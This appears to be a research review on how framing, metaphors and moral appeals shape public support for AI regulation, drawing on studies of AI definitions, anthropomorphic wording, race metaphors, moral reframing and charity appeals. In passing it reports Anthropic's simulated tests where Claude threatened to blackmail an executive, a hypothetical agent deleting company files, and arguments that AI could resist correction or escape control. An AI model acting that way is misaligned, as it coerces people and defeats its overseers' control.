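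Many of these messages also supplied the answers to the questions that followed. People who had just read that biased AI harms poor and minority communities were more likely to agree that it does, compared with people who had read nothing. That is worth knowing if the aim is to teach, though it says little about whether the lesson lasts or changes anyone's politics. The surveys did ask about policies, including a requirement that AI companies publish two independent audits of their training data, but none of the graphs shows a rise in support for any policy. The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, nonetheless tells them that talking about power increases support for regulation. (The messages on fairness, rights and justice belong with the later discussion of those frames.)

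### "It isn't conscious"

FrameWorks advises campaigners to begin by defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then add that it isn't aware or conscious as people are. The pilot survey tested five definitions of this kind on 250 people, who answered the same nine questions before and after reading one. Their answers became more accurate on average, and 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. The survey had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. A definition alone did not seem enough to teach people that AI can be biased.

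In the interviews and focus groups, the statement about consciousness had a more striking effect. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might take over. When they read that it has no consciousness, they were "seemingly reassured" and began to talk about AI as something that people control. FrameWorks counts this as a success, because people who no longer think about a takeover can pay attention to biased policing or health insurance. It does not report how many participants changed their minds, and without a control group it is hard to know how much the definition contributed.

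Someone who thinks that loss of control is a real danger would read the same transcripts with dismay, because they would think the researchers had talked people out of a justified worry. Both sides can accept that the definition calms people. They disagree about whether people should be calm, and better data on framing could not settle that, because it depends on what AI systems can do. FrameWorks assumes an answer when it describes the idea of AI as an existential threat as something a definition should correct.

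The definition also fits some systems better than others. It suits programs that score loan applications or predict where crimes will happen, the kinds of system that FrameWorks most wants the public to notice. But by 2026 companies were also selling AI agents, which take an instruction and carry out a long series of steps, such as writing and running software, without a person approving each one. Developers still train these systems on patterns in data, so the definition is true of how they came to work, but it leaves out what they do. The August 2026 toolkit from FrameWorks extends the definition slightly, saying that AI uses patterns to "make predictions or support decisions". An agent that deletes a company's files is doing more than supporting a decision. FrameWorks also tells campaigners in the toolkit not to describe AI as if it had agency of its own, advice that makes such accidents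 hard to explain.

Whether an AI system is conscious has little bearing on whether it could acquire dangerous goals, resist correction or escape human control. Morris summarises the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that a superintelligent system would develop its own goals, be able to defeat humans in pursuing them and be too complex to control. None of this requires the system to feel anything. A chess program beats strong players without any experience of wanting to win. There are other grounds for doubting the argument, and Morris thinks that stories of AI doom lead the public to overestimate very unlikely events.

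Morris makes the same confusion as the focus groups. Her list of attitudes towards AI treats the belief that AI might be sentient and the belief that it might have good or bad desires as one, and cites the same book for it. Consciousness may matter indirectly, because people who believe a chatbot can suffer might hesitate to switch it off. In that case, reminding them that it probably can't suffer would help keep humans in control.

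Campaigners may be able to correct the belief that AI is conscious without giving people false comfort. They could say that AI isn't conscious and doesn't need to be in order to do something its makers never intended. FrameWorks did not test a message like this, so its research doesn't show whether people would stay reassured, become worried again or find it confusing. Explaining human involvement could also help these campaigners, because it draws attention to the people who decide to build and release a dangerous system. But readers who learn that humans are involved at every stage may conclude that somebody must be in charge.

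### When AI "thinks" and "decides"

Critics of AI coverage often object to anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to a machine. They worry that phrases like "the model thinks" or "the system decides" will lead readers to overestimate what AI can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on Americans with no background in computer science. They recruited 900 people and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

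Most participants read seven or eight pages of fairly neutral articles about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems such as Netflix's. The researchers prepared two versions for each topic. One used AI as the subject of human verbs, as in "AI is crafting content", while the other presented it as an instrument and used plainer verbs, as in "AI is being used to produce content". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about topics including jobs, responsibility for harm, safety testing and loss of control.

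The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be with and without an effect. This method can support the conclusion that there was no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. With both topics combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the last, how well AI would compare with human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence on loss of control was also inconclusive, so the experiment leaves open whether describing a chatbot as an agent makes people more afraid of losing control of it. The experiment also lasted only a single session, so it could not show what years of such language might do.

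Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet containing excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulated tests in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. After reading it, they viewed AI's effect on society less positively (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). A large Bayes factor means that a change almost certainly occurred, but it does not measure the size of the change. The result on society is more reliable because participants answered the same question before and after reading, while the questions on testing differed. If the loss of confidence is real, it should concern anyone who uses frightening stories to argue for mandatory tests.

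Hou and colleagues found the evidence on loss of control from the Doomsday readers inconclusive. They compared these readers' answers with their own earlier ones, but the later questions made stronger claims, such as that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI, which is probably why average agreement fell in every group. On a five-point scale, it fell by 0.14 among Doomsday readers, 0.29 and 0.41 in the two groups who read about language models, and about 0.7 among those who read about recommendation systems. The smaller drop among Doomsday readers suggests that the warnings left them more worried about losing control than neutral articles would have.

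Content seems to have mattered more than style, and an older experiment supports this. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports that people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box, while pictures of menacing film robots did not change their opinions. This also fits what FrameWorks saw in its focus groups. Telling people outright that AI has no consciousness gives them a new claim to reason from, while changing a verb does not. Campaigners can probably spend less time on whether to say a model "decides" or "outputs", and more on what they tell people it has done.

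### Journeys, races, wars and buildings

Metaphors for AI's development, as well as for AI itself, can suggest who ought to act. Daniel Stone, a researcher at Cambridge, collected 300,000 words of discussion about AI by politicians, officials, companies, academics, campaigners and members of the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. *International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024) reports that four metaphors dominated the sample.

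Civil servants mostly described a journey. They were "on the path" or "navigating challenges", often without naming a destination, which makes it hard to hold them accountable. Companies preferred to describe a race, a journey with a prize that everyone is supposed to want. Campaigners and academics used many metaphors but often spoke of war, describing threats to democracy or privacy that society must unite to defeat. Political leaders also talked about building, using words like "foundations" and "blueprints". Stone likes this metaphor because it suggests that people should work together towards something useful and that they will regret cutting corners.

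He argues that campaigners' talk of war ends up helping the companies. A war needs an enemy, and campaigners disagree about whether theirs is Mark Zuckerberg, large companies in general or AI itself. The public distrusts technology companies but doesn't regard them as evil, so people settle on a foreign power such as China as the enemy and want their own country's companies to win the race.

This is plausible, but Stone did not test it. His sample can show which metaphors people used, though he presents it without counts of how often each appeared, and it cannot show that one group's metaphor caused another group's opinion. People may think of China because politicians keep mentioning it. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) derived his categories by sorting 685 metaphors from a linguistic database and checking them against 82 earlier studies. That should help researchers label passages more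 consistently, but it is not evidence about the metaphors' effects.

As evidence that metaphors affect opinion, his talk relied on a Stanford experiment about crime. Participants were more likely to want tougher policing if they read a text that called crime a beast, and social reform if the text called it a virus. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers repeated a version of the experiment in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) and found no such effect, so the Stanford result is a weak basis for predictions about AI.

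The race metaphor deserves more attention than the others because opponents of regulation use it openly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal analysis, quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America would beat China by outracing it in innovation, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". For anyone who wants AI companies to slow down, this is a counter-frame, an opponent's frame on the same issue. It presents safety rules as a handicap without denying that AI is dangerous. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) similarly complains that metaphors for AI emphasise competition at the expense of cooperation.

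People who favour safety rules also use the race metaphor. In one example from Stone's sample, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told American senators that testing and auditing should happen at "regular checkpoints" as companies race to be first. Runners expect to pass checkpoints and carry on. Stone thinks the rules of a race keep it fair but do not invite anyone to ask whether it should take place. Others might hear "race" as a warning, since "arms race" usually describes a contest that leaves both sides less safe.

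Few experiments appear to isolate the race frame, so researchers must mostly infer its influence on the public. A useful experiment would give one group a neutral account of AI development in America and China, a second group the same facts described as a race, and a third group an account of a race that endangers both countries. Researchers would then ask all three groups about domestic safety rules and about an agreement with China, because someone who reads about a race might want faster development at home and still support a treaty that lets both countries slow down.

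## Moral framing

Moral framing presents an issue as a matter of right and wrong. A practical argument for an AI testing bill is that a faulty system could cost hospitals money, while a moral argument is that it is wrong to experiment on patients who never agreed to it. A message can also combine the two kinds of appeal. A promise to beat China in AI appeals to national advantage and also to loyalty, which many people regard as a moral duty.

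Moral framing differs from emotional appeal, though the two often occur together. A photograph of a frightened child can upset people without any claim about what anyone ought to do, and a lawyer can argue unemotionally that a company has failed in its duty.

Moral reframing is a special case of moral framing. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (Völkel and Feinberg, 2016) describes it as appealing to an audience's values to argue for something that audience would usually oppose. A socialist who praises equality to other socialists is using moral framing but not moral reframing.

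### Five moral foundations

Most reframing experiments take their values from moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues. It divides moral concerns into five groups: harm and care, fairness, loyalty, authority, and purity or sanctity. In surveys, American liberals endorse harm and fairness more than conservatives do, while conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. The main dispute is whether the five foundations are really separate. *The Unifying Moral Dyad* (Schein and Gray, 2015) argued that liberals and conservatives both judge acts by whether somebody gets hurt, but disagree about who is being hurt. If so, an argument from purity is a form of argument about harm. *Ideology Justifies Morality* (Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, 2019) found that people's politics predicted their moral intuitions, so the foundations may also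 be partly a result of political allegiance.

### Describing the environment as dirty

In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) suspected that environmentalists had been using arguments that mainly suited liberals. Their assistants rated 232 newspaper opinion articles from 0 to 6 on how much each drew on five moral foundations. The ratings averaged 2.47 for harm and 1.24 for purity.

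They then recruited 308 Americans through Craigslist and randomly assigned each to read one of three texts. The harm text described the destruction of nature and asked readers to protect it. The purity text described how contaminated the environment had become and asked readers to clean it up. A control text covered the history of neckties. Among more conservative participants, those who read the purity text had more pro-environmental attitudes than those who read the harm text, by 0.60 points, or the necktie text, by 0.39. Their support for environmental laws was also 0.56 points higher than in the harm group and 0.29 higher than in the necktie group, though the latter difference was not quite significant. The texts made no significant difference to liberals' attitudes.

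These "more conservative" participants were barely right of centre. The average participant scored 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), and the published figures are estimates for someone one standard deviation above that, at about 4.4.

The texts differed in their pictures as well as their moral language. The purity text showed smog over a city, a forest full of garbage and a person drinking contaminated water, while the harm text showed tree stumps, a barren reef and cracked earth. Readers who care more about harm to people than harm to nature might respond more strongly to the purity pictures for that reason alone, as Schein and Gray would expect. The purity text also made people more disgusted, and disgust statistically accounted for part of its effect, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate a moral appeal from an emotional one.

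### Matched and mismatched arguments

Feinberg and Willer's *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) tested whether advocates adapt their arguments to their opponents unprompted. It asked 93 liberals to write a case for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, with a chance of a $50 bonus for success. Of these, 74% appealed to liberal values and 9% to conservative ones, while 34% contradicted conservative values. When conservatives argued to liberals that English should be the official language, 70% appealed to conservative values and 8% to liberal ones.

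Four experiments then tested arguments that did match the audience. Each had people read one short article and then measured their support on a five-point scale.

| Position argued for | Audience | Matched argument | Gain over the mismatched argument | Gain over a neutral article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act (258 people) | Conservatives | Purity: lack of insurance leaves more Americans infected | 0.38 | Not tested |
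| High military spending (306) | Liberals | Fairness: the military helps poor people get ahead | 0.52 | Not tested |
| Same-sex marriage (261) | Conservatives | Loyalty: gay couples are patriotic Americans | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| English as official language (278) | Liberals | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | Not tested | 0.42 |

Half a point is a large shift for one article to produce on a long-debated subject. But the samples were small, so the true gains are probably smaller, and in the two experiments without a neutral group, the difference may have arisen only because the mismatched argument put people off. The health care article also gave readers a selfish reason to agree, since anyone can catch a disease from an uninsured neighbour. None of the experiments tested whether the change lasted or held up against counterarguments.

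A follow-up study suggests that moral reframing may fail without a psychologist's help. The researchers showed 339 conservatives some of the arguments that liberals had written for same-sex marriage. The few that appealed to conservative values were no more persuasive than the rest. But among conservatives' arguments for making English the official language, those that appealed to liberal values did persuade liberals more.

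Other researchers' results vary. Feinberg and Willer cite an experiment by Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty in which appeals to loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle, with effects that lasted 14 weeks. They also cite Day, Fiske and colleagues, whose single-sentence appeals changed minds only among conservatives, and not in every study. In two later experiments with a total of 4,138 people, one using a nationally representative sample, a presidential candidate gained support for a progressive economic platform by defending it in terms of patriotism, family and tradition instead of equality and social justice. The gain came from conservatives and moderates.

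The largest relevant test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), is less encouraging. It tested eleven brief interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including one that appealed to loyalty, authority and purity. That appeal did not have the largest effect on any of the four outcomes, and even the best intervention raised support for climate policy by only 2.6%. The effects were also largely limited to people who were not climate sceptics, although reframing is meant to reach sceptics.

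### Shared values or a fellow conservative

*The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of university lecture notes on the 2013 paper, asks why moral reframing seems to work if the evidence for differences in moral psychology is weak. Feinberg and Willer had suggested two possible reasons. Readers may find an argument more convincing because it starts from values they hold. Or they may infer from words like "pure" and "patriotic" that the writer is one of them and trust the writer more, an explanation that does not require moral foundations theory.

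In *Party over Policy*, Cohen (2003) asked liberal and conservative students to judge welfare policies. Students judged each policy on its content when they had no information about the parties' positions, but when they learned where their party stood, they took its position whatever the policy contained. Cohen varied the information about the parties and not the moral argument, so the study shows that group membership could explain the effects of moral reframing, but not that it does.

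The 2015 studies favour shared values, but not decisively. Conservatives who read the loyalty article on same-sex marriage said it resonated more with their values, and this statistically explained their greater support. But they rated the article after reading it, and people who like an article for any reason will probably say it resonates with them. The experiment on official English provides better evidence, because participants reported how much they valued fairness before they read anything. The fairness article moved participants who valued fairness highly by 0.48 points and had no significant effect on those who didn't. However, liberals tend to value fairness more, and when the researchers included both ideology and fairness in the analysis, they could not determine which mattered.

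Neither paper varied the speaker. Researchers could attribute a loyalty argument and a fairness argument for the testing bill to a retired general for some readers and to a liberal professor for others. If conservatives preferred the loyalty argument from either speaker, values would be the better explanation. If they preferred the general whichever argument he made, campaigners would do better to spend their money on recruiting speakers like him than on rewriting their arguments.

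Moral language may also show which side the speaker is on. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports experiments in which liberals were much less willing to support a message against separating migrant families when it used conservative moral language. There was some evidence that they were even more reluctant when sharing it publicly. Conservatives largely did not mind which moral language a border control message used. An AI safety group with mostly liberal supporters could lose some of them by talking about the nation and its traditions.

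### Conviction and compromise

The psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral conviction, a person's sense that their position on an issue reflects their basic beliefs about right and wrong. Someone can feel strongly about a tax for practical reasons without having a moral conviction about it. *Moral Conviction and Political Engagement* (Skitka and Bauman, 2008) linked such convictions to turnout in presidential elections, on the right as well as the left. Moral conviction is therefore an advantage for a campaign that needs people to act as well as express support in polls.

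Moral framing can also make disagreements harder to resolve. Skitka, Bauman and Sargis (2005), in *Moral Conviction*, found that people with stronger moral convictions wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them, even after allowing for how strongly they held their views. In groups with mixed opinions, they were less cooperative and worse at agreeing on a procedure for settling the dispute. Ryan (2017), in *No Compromise*, found that people who saw an issue in moral terms were more likely to oppose compromises on it and to punish politicians who made them.

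The experiments closest to AI found the same drawback. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults. People read a moral argument, a practical argument or a control text about crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. Both kinds of argument turned people against the technologies. The moral arguments also made people less willing to compromise and more likely to see the issue as a matter of right and wrong, while the practical arguments made them less likely to see it that way. According to *Moral Gridlock?*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, uncompromising conviction may suit a group fighting for a policy on moral grounds, but it can stop legislators from acting at all.

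This matters for the testing bill because legislators would have to negotiate which systems count as the most capable, who tests them and what happens to one that fails. A supporter who thinks that any untested release is wrong may reject a bill with an exemption for small companies, and end up with no law. But someone who expects an untested system to cause a catastrophe might think a weak compromise is worse than no law, because it would let politicians say they had dealt with the problem. Moral framing makes more sense for that person than for someone who wants any reasonable bill to pass this year.

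### Moral arguments about AI

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint, suggests that some people already see AI this way. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would oppose it even if it proved beneficial. The question was hypothetical, and people can be wrong about what would change their minds. Still, someone who objects to AI as such may not support the testing bill, and may see it as a licence for something that should not exist. Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, the preprint's first author, complains in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026) that such critics are leaving important decisions to others.

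News coverage supplies some of the moral vocabulary. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the moral of 8,924 English-language articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American articles stood out for words such as "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", and used "community" and "cooperation" less. Much of this was not specific to AI, because North American news is more negative in general. The models rated 33% of its AI articles as negative, compared with 41% of its articles on other subjects. But exploitation and bias are matters of harm and fairness, so an American campaigner who borrows the vocabulary of the news may be repeating what Feinberg and Willer thought environmentalists had done.

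Here is the invented bill in that vocabulary, written for people who put harm and fairness first:

> Children and hospital patients will suffer first if a company releases an AI system that nobody has checked. It is unfair for them to bear the risk while the company profits. The most capable AI systems should pass independent tests before release.

The next version, also invented, is for people who care more about loyalty and authority:

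> Americans stand together to defend their country and their families. A company that releases an AI system nobody has checked endangers both and answers to no one. The most capable AI systems should pass independent tests before release.

No published experiment appears to compare messages like these, so it is a guess that conservatives would prefer the second. Environmentalists who talked about purity also had no opponents appealing to the same value, whereas opponents of AI regulation already appeal to loyalty. The Institute for Family Studies polled almost 6,200 Americans on a statement by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that the country must do everything it can to help its companies win. Of those polled, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. A reader reminded to defend America may conclude that the way to do so is to build AI faster.

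The institute removed the speakers' names from five such statements, so respondents judged the words without being told who said them. The most popular statement was Pope Leo XIV's call for developers to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work", with which 60% agreed. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite had 44% agreement. The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation had 32% agreement and 31% disagreement. These figures do not show that the Pope's frame is the most persuasive, since few people oppose moral discernment to begin with. People can also agree that developers should be thoughtful much more easily than they can support a law that makes them delay a product.

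Christian leaders have often framed AI in terms of human dignity. Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges to dignity, justice and labour. The Southern Baptist Convention, a large and mostly conservative Protestant body, had made dignity central to a 2023 resolution on AI. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) also said that the risk of AI weapons threatening humanity's survival deserved serious attention, and it described putting a human artefact in the place of God as idolatry. Religious audiences may therefore not find talk of catastrophe foreign, but there seems to be no published experiment on whether appeals to dignity or warnings about idolatry make believers more willing to support AI safety laws.

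Waytz and Young (2019) trace the older complaint, "playing God", to *Frankenstein* and find it throughout people's opposition to science and technology. *God or the Machine?* examined how religiosity relates to negative attitudes towards AI among 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans, and considered aversion to playing God as one possible reason for a link. Surveys like these can't show whether accusing developers of playing God would change anyone's mind. The accusation would also fit the testing bill badly, because passing a test wouldn't make playing God acceptable.

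### Republicans and Democrats in 2026

In 2025, American voters were not divided by party over AI regulation as they were over climate change. That June, the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reported bipartisan opposition to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The institute itself opposes such bans, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop this one. In August, the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that majorities of both parties favoured five proposed rules, even though many people also saw merit in the argument that regulation could harm innovation.

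The disagreement was clearer among politicians, and much of it was within the Republican party. President Trump signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national policy, while Hawley attacked AI as a project of the rich. If voters follow their party as readily as Cohen's students did, opinion could divide quickly once each party settles on a position. Moral conviction would then make the division harder to reverse. Winning over liberals by condemning corporate greed might speed up the division if conservatives came to see AI safety as a liberal cause, although no experiment appears to have tested that for AI.

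Evidence from August 2026 suggests that conservatives are still open to persuasion. In dial tests reported in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), conservatives who had heard about AI's present problems and future risks grudgingly accepted government regulation. They distrusted bureaucracy and were more receptive to specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation". Liberals were also receptive to the specific measures. A campaigner speaking to conservatives may therefore do better to describe the test a bill would require before mentioning the agency that would enforce it.

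## Charity, rights and justice

Moral appeals also differ in how they present the people in danger. A charity frame presents them as passive recipients of help from people with money or expertise. A rights frame presents them as having claims that someone else has a duty to honour, while a justice frame attributes the problem to unfair treatment or unequal power. If a child is hungry, a charity might ask a stranger to feed her, a lawyer might argue that her government owes her food, and a campaigner might blame trade rules that rich countries wrote to suit themselves.

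Aid organisations have argued about these frames for about forty years. Their experience matters for AI because they tried both kinds of appeal on a large scale, and because researchers have since tested some of each side's assumptions.

### Live Aid and its legacy

The argument dates from Live Aid, a 1985 charity concert that the musician Bob Geldof organised for victims of famine in Ethiopia. It reportedly raised more than £150 million. Twenty years later, British charities ran the Make Poverty History campaign, through which they sought political pressure more than money. Its slogan was "justice, not charity", and it called on the leaders of the G8 countries, who were about to meet in Scotland, to agree to fair trade, debt relief and better aid. But many supporters took part by wearing a white wristband, and the best-known event that summer was another set of Geldof concerts.

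*Finding Frames* (Darnton and Kirk, 2011), a study that Oxfam initiated, argued that the British public had missed the point of the slogan and still thought about global poverty much as it had in the 1980s, as a relationship between a powerful giver and a grateful receiver. It argued that charities had kept this idea alive by offering supporters a transaction in which a donor gives money and a poor person's life improves, without the donor needing to know why the person is poor. Darnton told the development news site Devex that this approach had worked for fundraising, but that charities had needed increasingly heart-rending appeals, with less and less context, to keep donations up (*In UK, a rise in fundraising but deteriorating concern on global poverty*).

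Darnton and Kirk took the theory of deep frames from Lakoff and Crompton. They listed 21 surface frames that aid organisations use and looked for the deep frames beneath them. In the charity frame, for example, an organisation exists so that privileged people can share their wealth with the poor, while in the "change the system" frame it tries to shift power and reform institutions. If the theory is right, each appeal that uses the charity frame makes the "change the system" frame harder to understand.

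Kirk took the argument further in *Beyond Charity* (2012), complaining that aid organisations relied on consumer marketing for a job it was never suited to. From large agencies' published accounts for 2009–10, he estimated that traditional campaigning made up only about 10% of their combined activity in campaigning, trading, education and fundraising, though he admitted that the accounts did not allow a precise figure. He also noted that several big organisations depended on child sponsorship for much of their income. Such organisations can't easily tell their donors that sponsoring a child is the wrong way to think about poverty.

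In *Finding Irish Frames*, Murphy looked for the same patterns in Ireland. She analysed material that eight aid organisations produced in 2013, including websites, videos, advertisements, letters to donors and social media posts. Frames about charity, poverty and helping the poor dominated, and the usual call to action was transactional. Most of the people shown as victims or beneficiaries were women and children. The eight organisations volunteered from a membership body of about 50, and Murphy excluded emergency appeals, so her figures do not represent everything the Irish public saw.

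Her study assumed, but did not test, that such material helps to keep the public ignorant. It cites a 2012 survey of 1,000 people in which 85% thought supporting development was important, but only 39% thought aid made a considerable difference. In a survey the next year, 53% felt powerless to bring about change. Years of charity appeals might have caused that feeling, but so might news about corruption, since 55% in the same survey thought corruption in recipient countries made donating pointless.

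### Fundraisers against their colleagues

*The sweetest songs*, by MacQuillin, Crombie and Smyth, describes the dispute inside charities. Fundraisers often think they have a duty to use whatever pictures and stories raise the most money, because the money pays for food and medicine. Their colleagues who run the projects object that a picture of a starving baby strips people of their dignity and makes whole countries look helpless. It may also undo the work of the charity's education staff.

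MacQuillin and colleagues think the argument has lasted so long partly because charities judge the two groups by different targets. A fundraiser with an annual income target has little reason to give up money for better public understanding, and doing so would fall outside her role. They suggest that the organisation as a whole should decide how much income it will risk. Meanwhile, charities could let the people in the pictures tell their own stories.

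Few researchers had asked the people shown in charity appeals what they thought of them. Crombie found nine studies that had, covering groups such as homeless people in Britain and families in several African countries. Most interviewees understood why charities use sad pictures and did not want them to stop. They disliked appearing only as people in need, with nothing about what they had done to help themselves. These findings are awkward for both sides, perhaps more so for critics of charity appeals, who had often claimed to speak for the dignity of people they had not consulted.

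### Whether pity raises more money

The experiments suggest that charity appeals may not raise more money than the alternatives, although their critics usually concede that they do.

The best-known evidence concerns the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to help one particular person than to help many unnamed ones. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 for completing a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who had read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who had read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave only $1.43, so adding statistics to a child's story appears to reduce donations.

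Later research has made the effect look much smaller. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016), a meta-analysis of 41 results, found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. A study would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and the Rokia experiment had about 50 in each. The effect was stronger when people saw a photograph of a single poor child who was not to blame for her situation, as on a traditional charity poster.

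Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, then reanalysed the pooled results and found signs of publication bias, with positive results more likely to appear in journals. They also repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect. The replication is not a perfect test, because its participants made hypothetical donations while the original participants gave real money, and sympathy may matter more when a donation would actually help a child. Still, the evidence is too weak for a campaign to assume that showing a single victim will double its income.

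Other experiments have compared sad appeals with hopeful ones. MacQuillin and colleagues report that Xu and Huang's meta-analysis of 27 studies found no significant difference between messages about what a donation would achieve and messages about what would happen without it. Results vary among individual studies. For instance, sad faces tend to raise more money when people have little time or information, while happy faces may work better with donors who already feel involved.

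Most of this research does not address the dispute between charity and justice. "Your gift will feed her," "Without your gift she will go hungry" and a poster of a smiling child are all charity appeals. A 2016 experiment by Hudson and others came closer by comparing a traditional advertisement, which used a negative image and language that made the recipient seem helpless, with one that used a positive image and tried to connect the donor to the recipient. People felt different emotions after the two advertisements but gave very similar amounts.

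*Toward a Science of Delivering Aid with Dignity* (Thomas, Otis and colleagues, 2020) also tested how such language affects the people who receive the aid. The researchers gave money to 565 residents of poor settlements in Nairobi, with one of three randomly assigned descriptions of its purpose: to relieve poverty, to help people pursue their own goals, or to help them support their communities. Recipients given either of the last two descriptions felt more capable and expected to do better in life than those told the money was to relieve poverty. The community description also led more recipients to choose videos about business skills over entertainment. In a separate study, that description did not make donors less willing to contribute, so at least in this case, a charity could respect recipients' dignity without losing donors' support.

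ideas42's *Framing Research Literature Review* (2024) describes research by Wang, Wang and Jiang that found calling a donation a "gift" made appeals more effective, though less so among donors who wanted to keep a social distance from the recipients. If so, the hierarchy between giver and receiver attracts some donors and puts off others.

All these findings come from a small body of research. According to the Norman Lear Center's *Charitable Giving in Mass Media* (2021), there is relatively little research on giving and even less on media messages about it. Charities also test their own mailings, and unpublished results from those tests may explain fundraisers' confidence in sad pictures. Judging by the published evidence, an organisation that switched to more respectful appeals would probably lose less money than its fundraisers fear.

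### Whether charity appeals weaken politics

The second claim is that charity appeals make people less likely to demand political change. Darnton and Kirk could point out that charities' income had grown while public concern about global poverty had fallen. But concern had been unusually high during Make Poverty History, so it was likely to fall afterwards whatever charities did, and the 2008 financial crisis gave British people more immediate worries. Without a comparison to a similar public that had not seen the appeals, nobody can say how much the appeals contributed to the fall.

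The campaign also counts against the strongest version of the claim. Kirk wrote in *Beyond Charity* that it had undeniably made the G8's agreement more likely. It is hard to see how charities could have mobilised so many people in 2005 if twenty years of the Live Aid legacy had left the public incapable of political action. The charities may have failed to change how those people thought about poverty, as Darnton and Kirk believed, but they did get them to put pressure on governments.

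Older research gives the claim some support. For *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed Americans television news stories that covered an issue through either one person's case or general trends and conditions. Viewers were more inclined to hold the poor responsible for their own poverty after stories about individual poor people, and more inclined to hold society or the government responsible after stories about general conditions. A charity that tells only individual stories might have a similar effect. However, charity posters choose victims whom nobody would blame, such as a seven-year-old in Mali, so they are unlikely to make donors blame the poor for their poverty.

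A transaction might also weaken political engagement by letting people feel that they have done their part. Psychologists have found that small acts of support sometimes lead to larger ones and sometimes do not. *The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014) found that one important factor was whether others could see the first act. People who had shown token support in private went on to help more than people who had shown it in public, perhaps because the second group had already made the good impression they wanted. This concern applies more to visible tokens such as wristbands than to donations, so it also applies to the badges that rights campaigns often hand out.

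Darnton and Kirk's claim that charity appeals have a lasting effect on a country's politics is plausible, but no one has shown that it is true.

### Whether rights appeals mobilise people

Even if charity appeals weaken politics, rights appeals may not strengthen it. In *Human Rights Organizations as Agents of Change*, McEntire, Leiby and Krain (2015) tested three kinds of campaign message opposing sleep deprivation in interrogations: information about the practice, the story of someone who had suffered it, and a call to act. The personal story was generally the most effective.

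This is good news for human rights organisations, which tell many such stories. But all three messages came from a human rights campaign, so the experiment cannot show that talking about rights works better than asking for help. If anything, it suggests that rights campaigners do best when they use a method common in charity posters and focus on a single person whom the audience can picture. Charities and rights groups can tell the same story, but a charity asks the audience to relieve a prisoner's suffering, while a rights group asks them to make a government stop causing it.

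The American debate on immigration offers a more direct comparison. In *Rights, Economics, or Family?* (2016), Bloemraad, Silva and Voss used survey experiments in California to test arguments for giving legal status to immigrants who lacked it. Appeals to human rights did not increase support. An argument about keeping families together produced the largest gain, but only among conservatives. Many immigrants' advocates had assumed that appealing to rights would work for them because it had worked for the civil rights movement. However, that movement was demanding rights that the Constitution already promised to its members as citizens. Listeners who doubt that a right exists may think that a speaker who appeals to it is making an unjustified claim.

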